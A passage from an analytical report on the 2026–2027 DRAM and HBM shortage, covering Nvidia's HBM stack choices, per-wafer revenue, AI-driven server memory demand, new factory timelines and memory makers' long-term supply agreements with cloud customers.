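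The options with less memory are cuts of 25–50% from TrendForce's 384 GB. The cut looks much larger in news stories, which compared the samples with the 1 TB that Nvidia had originally announced. Part of the difference from 1 TB is probably just a change in what counts as one processor. Tom's Hardware describes the 1 TB version as having four compute chiplets and 16 stacks of memory, while the smaller capacities fit a processor with eight stacks.

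Removing layers saves wafers without making the memory slower. A stack's speed depends on how many data wires it has and how fast each one runs, and an 8-layer stack has as many wires as a 12-layer one. Nvidia cares most about that speed, according to TrendForce. HBM4E would run at 14–16 gigabits per second per wire, compared with 11–12 for an improved HBM4. Nvidia therefore has a good reason to give up layers rather than HBM4E, if it can get HBM4E.

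Going from 12 layers to 8 reduces the number of DRAM dies in each processor by a third. The saving in wafers is a little larger because shorter stacks fail less often. If 99% of layers bond successfully, the maker must start with about 108 good dies for a processor with 12-layer stacks and 69, or 36% fewer, for one with 8-layer stacks. The same wafers could then supply 56% more processors.

Whether PC buyers benefit depends on what Nvidia and the memory makers do with the saving. According to TrendForce, using fewer layers gives each processor less memory but lets Nvidia ship more processors. If Nvidia ships 56% more processors, HBM uses as many wafers as before. Wafers become available for other products only if something else limits Nvidia's output, such as packaging capacity, or if the memory makers decide to make less HBM. TrendForce says Nvidia cares more about speed than about shipping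 more processors, so some wafers could be saved. But it also expects HBM to be short all year, so other AI companies would probably buy what Nvidia didn't.

Other cuts might help more. TrendForce reports that cloud companies and server makers chose smaller RDIMMs in the first half of 2026, that several cloud companies were considering less HBM for their own AI chips, and that Nvidia halved the LPDDR memory on its next Vera Rubin modules. The RDIMM and LPDDR cuts directly reduce demand for conventional DRAM, without memory makers having to convert production lines from HBM.

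Nvidia hadn't settled the HBM specification for Rubin Ultra by early August. TrendForce expected HBM4E testing in the second half of 2026 to decide it (*Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens*, 2026). By 8 September, Nvidia was reportedly moving towards 8-layer stacks because of rising memory costs (Wang, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, 2026). Memory makers will need to start many of the wafers in the first half of 2027 for a launch later that year, so a late change of plan would add little to the supply of PC memory before 2028.

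## How much of the squeeze comes from HBM and how much from ordinary server memory?

The usual explanation for the PC memory shortage is that HBM is taking the wafers. S&P Global (2026), for example, said in January that makers were shifting capacity to highly profitable HBM, leaving ordinary DRAM in short supply. TrendForce's figures support the claim about wafers. At an event in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce put HBM's share of the three big makers' DRAM wafers at 23% in 2026 and nearly 30% in 2027, according to 장 (2026) in *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'*. This is almost exactly what it had forecast in June, so Nvidia's interest in shorter stacks doesn't seem to have changed the estimate much.

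The claim about profit was already becoming outdated in January. Since the first quarter of 2026, memory makers have earned more per wafer from ordinary server memory than from HBM.

### How server memory overtook HBM

TrendForce compares the two products by estimating the revenue from one wafer, using die size, yield and the price per gigabit:

revenue per wafer = dies per wafer × share of dies that work × gigabits per die × price per gigabit

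At a trade ratio of 3, HBM has to sell for about three times as much per gigabit as DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer.

TrendForce's free releases don't give its inputs, but the SK hynix densities in the previous section allow a rough calculation. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. If 90% of the ordinary dies work and 56% of the HBM dies end up in a working stack, the wafer produces about 18,800 gigabits of ordinary DRAM or 6,300 gigabits of HBM, which is roughly Micron's ratio of 3 to 1. TrendForce put the average HBM price for 2026 at $1.67 per gigabit, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026), another account of the Seoul event. At that price, the HBM wafer brings in about $10,600. At $1.90 per gigabit, Counterpoint's average for all DRAM in the third quarter, the ordinary wafer brings in about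 $35,800.

In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E sold for more than four times as much per gigabit as DDR5, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), so an HBM wafer earned at least a third more than a DDR5 wafer. That release, from October 2025, predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce reported in June 2026 that this had happened, using a 64 GB DDR5 RDIMM for the comparison.

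The timing fits the price data. Contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026). With HBM prices unchanged, that would have cut a fourfold HBM premium to about 2.4 times the price of server DRAM. TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise roughly another 270% in 2026. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, HBM sold for nearly the same price as conventional DRAM by the second quarter, although it cost about three times as much to make.

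HBM prices fell behind server memory prices because makers and buyers set them once a year. Nvidia opened talks about its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power, and the early prices for HBM3E were well below those of 2025. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) adds that a new supplier's entry also held prices down (presumably Samsung, which Nvidia had been slow to approve). The server memory shortage began in the third quarter of 2025, and makers could raise RDIMM prices at each new negotiation. They also reopened some of the cheap HBM contracts late in 2025, but TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* for the third quarter of 2026 still puts the average HBM price slightly lower in 2026 than in 2025.

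HBM took wafers from other products in 2026 even though it brought in less revenue per wafer. Some makers had begun moving wafers out of HBM for that reason, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (December 2025). But HBM's share of wafers rose over 2026 because makers had contracts to fill and AI servers need HBM before anything else. Without it, cloud companies would have less use for the RDIMMs that earn the makers so much.

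### What HBM will cost in 2027

Memory makers used the high price of server memory to bargain for higher HBM prices. Negotiations over 2027 supply began in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce expected the makers to divide their wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM according to the price they got. Son In-jun, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, says in 권 (2026), *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*, that HBM has to earn a matching price when ordinary memory becomes more profitable because the two products share capacity. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, cites industry sources who also pointed to demand for Nvidia's Rubin processors, the higher cost of making HBM4, and long-term agreements that tie up capacity as reasons for higher HBM prices.

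In November, TrendForce forecast that the price of HBM4 would rise from at least $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 to between $3 and $5.50 in 2027. The bottom of that range is only 46% higher, though 장 describes the rise as more than a doubling. The average price of all HBM rises 122% in the forecast, from $1.67 to $3.70. HBM4, which is newer and more expensive, grows from 31% of shipments to 51%, but at 2026 prices that shift would raise the average by only about 7%. Nearly all of the increase comes from higher prices for the same kind of memory, or from the still more expensive HBM4E, for which makers were discussing $5 or more.

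Reports of actual deals mostly fall in the middle of TrendForce's range. *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) reports that the investment bank Cantor heard at a trade show in August that SK hynix would charge Nvidia $4 per gigabit, Broadcom $4.50 and AMD $5. In October, Son put Samsung's HBM4 at around $4 to the high $4s, and some of SK hynix's at just over $3. The two accounts of SK hynix's prices don't match well, and neither company has confirmed a price. At $4, the 288 GB in a Vera Rubin processor would cost $9,216, compared with $4,723 at $2.05.

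Even at these prices, HBM may still earn less per wafer than ordinary DRAM. If ordinary DRAM sells for $1.90 per gigabit and the trade ratio is 3, HBM has to sell for $5.70 per gigabit to earn as much. That is above the top of TrendForce's range for HBM4, and ordinary DRAM was still getting more expensive at the end of 2026. The calculation uses an average for all DRAM, so the break-even price for any one product could be quite different. But it suggests that a maker with a spare HBM wafer in 2027 would want to use it for RDIMMs. PC makers would have to outbid server companies to get it.

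### Can HBM alone shrink the supply of PC memory?

Even after HBM takes its wafers, the supply of other DRAM should grow in 2027. If HBM is a share *s* of all DRAM bits in 2026, total supply grows by 24% and HBM grows by 55%, the middle of TrendForce's range, the rest grows by

(1.24 − 1.55*s*) / (1 − *s*) − 1

TrendForce estimates *s* at 8% or 9%, which gives about 21%. Under TrendForce's older, higher forecast, in which HBM reaches 13% of bits by the end of 2027, other DRAM still grows by about 18.5%. HBM output would have to reach 3.7 times its 2026 level before the supply of other DRAM stopped growing.

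The calculation assumes that the 24% includes HBM. It probably does, because TrendForce calculates HBM's share as a percentage of total DRAM bit supply, and said in its 30 July outlook that HBM's need for wafers will hold back growth in overall DRAM bits. However, the 24% comes from the contents list of TrendForce's July report on 2027, where one heading mentions "DRAM and HBM" as though they were separate. If the figure excludes HBM, other DRAM grows by the full 24%, which strengthens the case that HBM is not the only cause.

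### Why servers need so much more ordinary memory

Ordinary server memory would therefore have to account for the rest of the squeeze. In October 2025 TrendForce expected server shipments to grow by around 4% in 2026. They grew by 17%, and by November 2026 TrendForce expected 21% growth in 2027, according to Sean.

AI agents add to the demand for ordinary server memory because they give ordinary processors (CPUs) more to do. A chatbot answers in one go, but an agent works in a loop. The model selects a step, a CPU runs the program or search required, and the result goes back to the model. CPUs also schedule the work, prepare the data and manage the memory. Each CPU needs its own RDIMMs or LPDDR, so more CPUs require more ordinary DRAM.

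According to TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand*, AI servers used to have one CPU for every eight AI processors and are moving to one for every four or fewer. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one for every two. At these ratios, 72 AI processors would have 9, 18 and 36 CPUs respectively. TechInsights describes a shift from one CPU for every four AI processors towards equal numbers. Both firms expect a large increase, though they disagree about the starting and final ratios.

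Longer conversations and documents also need more memory. As a model processes a text, it saves intermediate results in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new word. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. When it outgrows the HBM, the server can move part of it to cheaper memory. TechInsights' *System Memory is No Longer an Afterthought in AI Server Design* (2026) predicts that this will lead to more DDR memory per gigabyte of HBM in servers that run AI models.

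Cloud companies have also been buying more general-purpose servers, which don't have AI processors. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) attributes this to the move from training models to running them. The companies' orders spread from the largest RDIMMs to RDIMMs of several sizes, which put much more of the ordinary DRAM market under pressure.

Nvidia's servers compete with phones and thin notebooks for memory more directly, because the servers' CPUs use the same LPDDR5X, on SOCAMM modules. According to TrendForce, Nvidia decided to halve the amount on its next Vera Rubin modules because it expected LPDDR5X to remain scarce through 2027. If a company with Nvidia's purchasing power can't rely on getting enough, notebook makers will probably struggle too. But the decision does free some LPDDR5X for them, although TrendForce doesn't say how much.

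### Adding servers to the budget

TrendForce's August figures allow the calculation to include server memory. HBM and RDIMMs together make up 51% of DRAM bits in 2026, so if HBM is 9%, RDIMMs are 42%. TrendForce expects the combined supply of HBM and server DRAM to grow by 27% in 2027. The table below calculates the rest, using three times as many wafers per bit for HBM as for other DRAM.

| | Share of bits, 2026 | Growth in bits, 2027 | Share of wafers, 2026 | Share of wafers, 2027 |
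| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | 9% | 55% | 23% | 28% |
| RDIMMs | 42% | 21% | 36% | 33% |
| All other DRAM | 49% | 21% | 42% | 39% |

The wafer shares for HBM are close to TrendForce's own 23% and nearly 30%, which gives the method some support. Ordinary server memory uses more wafers than HBM in both years, but HBM accounts for more of the growth. Measured by the ordinary DRAM it could produce, the capacity added in 2027 goes about 44% to HBM, 26% to RDIMMs and 30% to everything else. So the common explanation is roughly right about what changes in 2027.

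The surprising result is the last row. "All other DRAM" includes the memory in PCs, phones, graphics cards and televisions, and its supply grows by about 21%. That is very hard to square with 快科技's report that TrendForce expects PC memory supply to fall. Demand makes the puzzle worse, because TrendForce's November forecast has smartphone shipments falling by 7.8% in 2027 and laptop shipments by 10.6%, according to Sean. (In October it had expected only a low-single-digit fall for notebooks.)

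AI may also take much of the last row. SOCAMMs aren't RDIMMs, so they fall outside the 51%, and TrendForce may or may not count them as server DRAM in its forecast of 27% growth. One of its June reports is titled *AI Servers Absorbing LPDRAM Capacity*. AI chips also use GDDR7. But the 21% increase is about 10% of the world's DRAM output in 2026, which is more than the whole increase in RDIMMs. PC makers would get fewer bits than in 2026 only if AI took all of that increase as LPDDR and GDDR and phones gave up nothing, which seems unlikely.

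TrendForce may also have raised its estimate for servers between August and October. RDIMM supply would have to grow by about 45% instead of 21% for the supply of all other DRAM to stay flat. Demand could easily rise that much if there were 21% more servers with 20% more memory in each. But DRAM makers would have to take the wafers from phones and PCs, and the August figures don't show that.

A third possibility is that TrendForce meant wafers. 蘇's account of the September release describes a possible decline in capacity for PC DRAM. In the table, the share of wafers for all other DRAM falls from 42% to 39%. If memory makers process less than about 6% more wafers in total in 2027, fewer will go to these products, though finer manufacturing processes will still raise the number of bits. This would fit both TrendForce's wording in September and its supply figures. PC makers could then get more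 memory than in 2026 but less than they wanted. The number of bits for PCs could still fall if memory makers strongly favor phones over PCs, but TrendForce's free figures don't show such a fall.

### How long can cloud companies keep paying?

TrendForce expected the sufficiency ratio for DRAM, −1% to −2% in 2026, to fall further in 2027. Some of the industry people Cantor spoke to in August thought memory demand was growing 5 to 10 percentage points faster than supply. If DRAM supply grows by 24% and demand by 29–34%, a ratio of −1.5% falls to roughly −5% to −9%. This is probably near the upper end of the possible shortfall, because people who sell memory have reasons to overstate demand and the estimate also covered flash.

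The ratio also depends on what buyers can afford. In August, TrendForce estimated that DRAM and flash would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

On these figures, memory takes 68% of a budget that grows by 50%, so spending on memory rises by 117% and spending on everything else falls by 9%. "Everything else" includes buildings, power equipment, networks and the non-memory part of every processor. That fall is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's November forecast that AI chip shipments would grow by 54% in 2027, because cloud companies could hardly install that many more chips while spending less on everything around the memory. According to Sean, TrendForce had by then raised its forecast for growth in cloud spending to 60%, but with memory still at 68%, spending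 on everything else would fall by 3%.

So the 68% is probably too high, unless the companies raise their budgets further. TrendForce says they may have to spend more for the chips they want or put less memory in each system. They could choose smaller RDIMMs, use less HBM, or switch to AI chips with a model built permanently into the circuits. Shorter HBM stacks save less money than the cut in capacity suggests, because TrendForce expects 8-layer HBM to cost 10–20% more per gigabyte than 12-layer HBM, according to 박 (2026) in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. Both stacks need a base die that costs the same, but the 8-layer stack spreads that cost over less memory.

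For PC buyers, the RDIMM cuts matter most. RDIMMs make up about 42% of DRAM bits, so a 10% cut from the 2026 level would free about 4% of that year's DRAM bits for other buyers. That is more than twice the shortage TrendForce estimated for 2026.

### Are the makers holding back supply?

The market research firm IDC puts more of the blame on memory makers, calling supply "more controlled than constrained" in *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026). It says they learned from earlier slumps, when they built too much and prices collapsed. According to IDC, they now prioritize advanced processes and HBM over older products, manage output carefully and let prices rise instead of trying to fill every wafer. IDC still names AI demand as the main cause.

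A lawsuit filed in a California federal court on 25 June 2026 goes further, accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of illegally agreeing to fix supply and prices, according to Law360's *Major Chipmakers Sued For Price-Fixing Amid 'RAMpocalypse'*. The plaintiffs say the move to HBM was an excuse to keep the output of ordinary DRAM low, as Saleem (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK hynix, And Micron Now Face A US Federal Class-Action Lawsuit*. Federal courts had twice refused to infer an agreement just because the makers cut production at the same time. James (2026), in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*, explains that the new case relies on HBM for the missing evidence of an agreement.

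Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* reports that in November a judge refused to dismiss the case and found collusion plausible, comparing the companies to "hawks flying in formation". At that stage a US court assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks only whether they could amount to a violation, so the plaintiffs still have to prove them.

Both sides can use the revenue crossover. If ordinary server memory earned more per wafer from early 2026, the plaintiffs can ask why the makers kept increasing HBM's share. Yearly contracts are a good explanation for 2026, and so is the makers' desire to keep AI customers supplied. TrendForce also reported that some makers were already moving capacity back to DDR5 in late 2025, which is evidence against a deal to keep DDR5 scarce.

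The evidence is stronger against the idea that makers left capacity unused. TrendForce reported in July that they were trying to produce as many bits as possible in 2026 by getting more out of existing factories, moving to finer processes faster and switching products less often. 快科技 also described the big three as running at full capacity. In November 2025, TrendForce found that the makers were short of clean-room space, the dust-free factory floor that holds the machines. Samsung and SK hynix could expand their lines only slightly and Micron had to wait for a new factory, so spending more would have added very little to supply in 2026.

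IDC's argument works better for investment than for output, because a company can build too few factories and still run the ones it has at full capacity. The three makers have a motive to build cautiously. TechInsights expects them to generate about $300 billion in free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, some 65% more than in the whole of the previous decade. In November 2025, with server memory already scarce, TrendForce expected SK hynix to raise its spending by only 17%, to $20.5 billion, and Samsung by 11%, to $20 billion. Spending more then couldn't have added much supply in 2026, but it might have brought some new capacity forward. The limited spending could reflect ordinary caution after the last slump, and it doesn't require an agreement between the companies.

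## Why can memory makers not add enough capacity in 2027?

Memory makers are adding capacity, but demand is growing faster. TrendForce expects the world's DRAM bit supply to grow by 24% in 2027. Micron forecasts growth in the low-20% range for both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) forecast about the same growth for 2026. These forecasts show no slowdown in 2027, but supply can't grow much faster either, because companies must decide to build a factory years before it produces chips.

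### From decision to chip

A new factory usually takes three to five years. The company has to secure land, power and water, put up the building and fit out a clean room before it can install the machines. TrendForce names long waits for equipment as one of the limits on supply in 2027. Once the machines are installed, engineers run test wafers, which take about three months each, until enough of the dies work. Large customers also test the chips before they order them in volume.

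SK hynix is building its next big site at Yongin, south of Seoul. It chose the site in 2019 and broke ground on the first factory, Y1, in February 2025. *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* (Han, 2026) describes production floors stacked three high and a first clean room due by February 2027. *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026) reports that the first section was 85% complete by mid-November and that SK hynix expected its first production wafers in the fourth quarter of 2027. Even though SK hynix is hurrying, the building takes two years, and the machines and first wafers take at least eight months more. Most customers will get chips from those wafers in 2028.

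Micron announced its first new Idaho factory in September 2022 and expects wafers from it in mid-2027, nearly five years later. In September 2025, Micron expected them in the second half of 2027, so a year of record prices has brought the date forward by a few months at most.

Buying an existing factory building saves only some of the time needed to add capacity. In March 2026 Micron completed its purchase of a site at Tongluo from Powerchip (PSMC), a smaller Taiwanese chipmaker. Micron expected meaningful shipments from the site from its fiscal year 2028, which starts in September 2027, about a year and a half after the purchase.

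Memory makers can add wafers most quickly by converting a line they already own. Samsung has closed an old flash factory at Hwaseong and is expanding DRAM production there. According to *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* (Chen, 2026), general-purpose DRAM capacity should rise by about 15% by the end of 2026. This is probably the biggest single addition to ordinary memory for 2027 if the figure covers all of Samsung's general-purpose DRAM, but the effect is much smaller if it covers only the Hwaseong campus.

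### How much comes from finer processes?

Moving an existing production line to a finer process is faster than building a new one. Micron shipped the first samples from its newest process, 1γ (1-gamma), in February 2025 and expected it to produce most of the company's DRAM bits by mid-2026. TrendForce considers Micron the most aggressive of the three big makers in changing processes.

Micron says each new process now adds fewer bits per wafer than earlier ones did, and lists this as a limit on supply, along with clean-room space and HBM. Finer processes also tend to need more steps, so more machines have to fit into the same clean room.

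TrendForce attributes its 24% to new factories and finer processes together. A rough split is possible with a forecast from Bank of America, which Saleem (2026), in *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*, reports second-hand. The bank expects South Korea's working memory wafer capacity to grow by less than 10% a year, because Samsung and SK hynix are also closing old lines. Suppose the whole world processes 10% more DRAM wafers in 2027. HBM's share of wafers rises from 23% to 28% in the estimate in the previous section, which by itself cuts the bits from an average wafer by 4%. To reach 24% anyway, makers need about 17% more bits from each wafer of the same product:

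1.10 × 1.17 × 0.96 ≈ 1.24

On these numbers, finer processes add more output than extra wafers do. The Korean figure leaves out Micron and China's CXMT, which may be growing faster. If they raised the worldwide increase in wafers to 15%, the gain needed from finer processes would fall to about 12%.

Very little of the growth can come from new buildings. TrendForce said in July that construction, equipment installation and raw material preparation would delay any meaningful increase from them until the second half of 2027, with substantial output only in 2028. For most of 2027, the extra wafers have to come from factories that were already running or nearly finished. TrendForce named two such sites in November 2025 in *High Server DRAM Demand Drives Expansion by Major Suppliers*, Samsung's P4L line and SK hynix's new M15X factory, and said that SK hynix was converting other space at Cheongju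 to HBM. Some of the new wafers will go to HBM, which is another reason to expect only limited relief for buyers of other memory.

### Which factories open when?

Most of these dates come from the companies' statements in 2026. Samsung gave the date for its P5 factory in November 2025.

| Project | First output | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung, Hwaseong conversion | 2026 | General-purpose DRAM |
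| Micron, Idaho 1 | Mid-2027 | DRAM |
| Micron, Tongluo (Taiwan) | From September 2027 | DRAM; Micron also plans a second clean room of similar size |
| SK hynix, Yongin Y1 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Advanced DRAM; about 20,000 wafers a month at first |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5 | 2028 | Memory, including HBM |
| Micron, Hiroshima (Japan) | Second half of 2028 | DRAM |
| Micron, Idaho 2 | Late 2028 | DRAM |
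| SK hynix, Yongin Y2 and Cheongju M17 | After 2028, judging by Y1 | Board approved 54 trillion won (about $35 billion) in August 2026 |
| Micron, New York | 2030 | DRAM |

Industry sources cited in *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026) put the first stage of Yongin at 20,000 wafers a month. That would add about 1% to the very roughly two million wafers that the world's DRAM factories process each month. TrendForce expects HBM's share of the big three's wafers to rise by almost seven percentage points in 2027.

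The factory dates fit both TrendForce's July outlook and the October press summaries, which put most of the new capacity around 2029. Idaho 1, Tongluo and Y1 start in 2027 and can install more machines during 2028. P5, Hiroshima and Idaho 2 start in 2028, so they are unlikely to produce at scale before 2029.

Micron's Hiroshima plant may be even later than its official date. EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* reports that Micron will move machines into the building only in the second half of 2028 and will raise output in stages after that. If installation takes as long as at Yongin, the first useful output will come in 2029. Micron also plans to spend more in fiscal 2027 than it had intended, mainly on clean rooms that open from late 2028. So 2029 is a reasonable estimate for most of the announced capacity, but some relief should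 come in 2028.

Saleem's headline gives a more pessimistic estimate, that SK hynix may add only a sixth of its planned capacity by 2028. But that estimate comes from an unnamed person in Taiwan's memory industry, and SK hynix has since said it is bringing construction forward. The longest delays are at sites that don't matter for this shortage. In June the South Korean government, Samsung and SK hynix presented a plan that includes four more factories (Uko, 2026, *South Korea unveils $520 billion investment plan with Samsung and SK Hynix*). Saleem reports that the new sites planned in the country's southwest could take ten years to complete.

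### Could CXMT or Taiwan's makers fill the gap?

CXMT, with 9% of DRAM revenue, is the memory maker most likely to ease the shortage earlier. Most outside estimates in 2025 put its capacity at 250,000 to 300,000 wafers a month. It makes DDR5, and Chinese module brands such as Gloway have sold memory sticks with its chips since early 2025. If CXMT also makes 9% of the world's bits and raises its output by a quarter, it would add a little over 2% to world supply, slightly more than the shortage TrendForce estimated for 2026.

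However, TrendForce's 24% is a worldwide figure, so it presumably already includes CXMT's growth. CXMT would make memory less scarce in 2027 than TrendForce expects only if it grew faster than TrendForce assumed.

US policy makes it harder for CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, to add capacity. Since October 2022, export rules have restricted the sale of American chipmaking machines to Chinese factories that make advanced DRAM. CXMT also can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that its bigger rivals use to print their finest patterns. It can process more wafers, but it gets fewer bits from each one than those rivals do.

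The other obstacle is a US law, passed in December 2022, that bars federal agencies from buying electronics containing CXMT's chips starting in December 2027. A PC maker that sells to these agencies would have to keep CXMT's memory out of the machines it sells them, and may find it simpler to avoid the chips altogether. Module makers that sell mainly to Chinese consumers don't have this problem.

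CXMT is also shifting towards servers. Its server revenue overtook its mobile revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis* (2026). PC buyers outside China may therefore benefit mostly indirectly, because a Chinese cloud company that buys RDIMMs from CXMT needs fewer from Samsung or SK hynix.

Taiwan's makers can do less to add capacity. Nanya plans to invest more than NT$200 billion ($6.2 billion) in 2027, about four times its 2026 budget (James, 2026, *Nanya to quadruple capital spending to $6.2 billion in 2027*). But in the second quarter of 2026 it shipped less memory than in the first, while its prices rose by more than 70%.

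PSMC makes DRAM on old 25- and 38-nanometre processes, which restrict it to low-capacity DDR4 chips, as TrendForce explained in January 2026. TrendForce expected PSMC to get a licence for Micron's 1Y process within a year. That process would allow higher-capacity DDR4 chips, but it is four generations older than 1γ. In July, TrendForce said that Taiwanese makers' new factories were still under construction and that their extra output couldn't fill the gap the big makers had left in consumer DRAM. More Taiwanese DDR4 would eventually help people with older PCs but would do very little for the supply of DDR5.

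### Why makers hesitate to build

A DRAM factory costs billions of dollars up front. Once it is built, the owner does better to keep it running as long as chip prices cover materials, power and wages, even if they are far too low to recover the investment. So when demand drops, output stays high for a while and prices collapse.

In 2022 and 2023, PC makers, phone makers and chipmakers were left with large stocks after the pandemic surge in PC and phone buying ended. The contract price of the 8Gb DDR4 chip fell 68%, from $4.10 in September 2021 to $1.30 in August 2023. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and Micron made a net loss of $5.8 billion in its fiscal year 2023. Both cut their investment heavily, SK hynix by more than half. Without those cuts, the industry might have started building some of the clean rooms it lacks in 2026.

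Castellano (2026) warns in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* that a glut may come when the factories now under construction start production. This is plausible because P5, Hiroshima and Idaho 2 all start in 2028, and nobody knows how much memory AI companies will want by the time those factories are full. Each maker wants more capacity if the boom lasts, but if all three expand and the boom ends, they all lose money.

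The losses of 2023 are a weaker reason for caution than they used to be, however. Micron's net income was $37.7 billion in the quarter that ended in early September 2026, so it was earning as much as it lost in all of 2023 roughly every two weeks. It has also moved some of the risk to its customers. Evertiq reports that Micron has signed 26 "take-or-pay" agreements, under which customers owe money even if they don't take the memory, and that their commitments come to $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. Micron expects these agreements to bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030, but the rest still depends on the market.

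SK hynix is limiting its risk in another way, by building early but leaving room to buy the machines later. In August its board approved 35.2 trillion won for Y2 and 19.1 trillion for M17, as 권 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*. In October its finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said the company would put up the shells of its new factories sooner but open the clean rooms in stages, according to 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*. The shell takes the longest to build and the machines cost the most, so SK hynix can finish the shell, wait to see how strong demand is before it pays for the machines, and still have wafers within a year or so of deciding.

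## Who gets the memory that is left for PCs?

Swain (2026) reports in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* that Micron had committed more than 75% of its 2027 output by the end of September 2026, and that most of its talks with customers were already about 2028. Kinghorn (2026), in *80% of Samsung's data center memory is already sold for 2027*, gives a similar figure for Samsung on 21 October, but only for the memory it sells to data centres.

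Some of Micron's committed output will go to PC and phone makers, so PCs don't lose the whole 75%. The shortage falls entirely on companies without an agreement. Suppose memory makers have 100 units to sell, have promised 75 of them, and face a total demand of 105. Customers with agreements get their 75, which leaves 25 for everyone else, who want 30. A shortage of about 5% across the market therefore becomes a shortage of about 17% for buyers without agreements.

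### Who comes first

According to TrendForce's *Memory LTA Outlook* (March 2026), North American cloud companies get top priority. Chinese firms and consumer electronics brands, which would include PC and phone makers, come next, and the memory makers check closely whether these buyers have enough cash. The public abstract doesn't mention module makers, but their own complaints suggest that they come last.

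Micron's shipments fit the same pattern. In the quarter that ended around May 2026, the company shipped fewer bits to phone and PC customers than in the previous quarter and more to cloud companies, according to *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, a transcript of its June call.

Micron's gross margin on sales to PC and phone customers was 87%, the same as in its core data-centre business and higher than the 83% in its cloud business. These margins cover flash as well as DRAM, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that PC makers can't get priority just by matching the price cloud companies pay. Cloud companies also offer to buy fixed amounts for years ahead and to pay partly in advance.

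### What a long-term agreement contains

Memory supply contracts used to typically last a year, with quarterly talks that moved the price by no more than about 10% either way, according to TrendForce News' *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Reportedly Shift to Short-Term, Post-Settlement Deals* (2026). In early 2026, prices were rising so fast that memory makers were reluctant to fix them at all. They moved some big customers to short contracts, a few of which set the final price afterwards, based on the market rate. When long agreements returned in 2026, their terms were much better for the makers than those of the old contracts.

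Micron had signed 16 of these agreements by June. Those with automotive customers generally run for three years and the others typically for five, to the end of 2030. Each customer must buy a set volume. The largest agreements generally have a price floor, and a ceiling set at the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Micron says that even at the floor, its gross margin would be well above its margin in the best quarter of any earlier boom. New products such as DDR6 will cost extra.

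At the minimum prices, 14 of the 16 agreements are worth about $100 billion. According to S&P Global (2026), customers agreed to provide about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit (banks' promises to pay). Micron will return the deposits late in the agreements' terms.

The 16 agreements covered only about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume, so much of the 75% it had committed for 2027 must come from agreements it signed after June or from ordinary, shorter ones.

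PC makers don't seem to have had a large part in the first 16 agreements. Fortune (2026) describes the customers as four large cloud companies, some medium-sized technology companies and nine smaller automotive suppliers. Micron says three customers were medium-sized and that the agreements include the consumer market. If both accounts are right, at most three of the 16 customers make PCs or phones.

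The Korean makers have published less about their terms, and most of what is known comes from Korean newspapers. TrendForce News' *SK hynix Reportedly Removes Price Cap in Memory Long-Term Agreements* (2026) relays a report that SK hynix had stopped offering a price cap in these agreements. Kim and Song (2026), in *Five-Year Memory Chip Contract to Boost Revenue Stability*, report that Samsung had finalised contracts with its five biggest data-centre customers by August and was close to agreement with five AI-related customers. Details of advance payments to the two Korean companies come from newspaper reports relayed by TrendForce.

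| | Micron | SK hynix | Samsung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Typically five years, but three for automotive customers | Three to five years | Three to five years |
| Price | Floor, usually with a ceiling | Floor, reportedly no ceiling | Not public |
| Money in advance | $22 billion in deposits and guarantees from the first 16 agreements | 10–30% of the contract's value in talks with Microsoft and Google | More than $10 billion under discussion with Microsoft |
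| If the customer buys too little | It still owes the money | SK hynix can keep the advance | Samsung deducts the shortfall from the advance |
| Coverage | About 20% of DRAM volume in June | About ten customers in final talks in August | 60–70% of memory capacity once current talks end |

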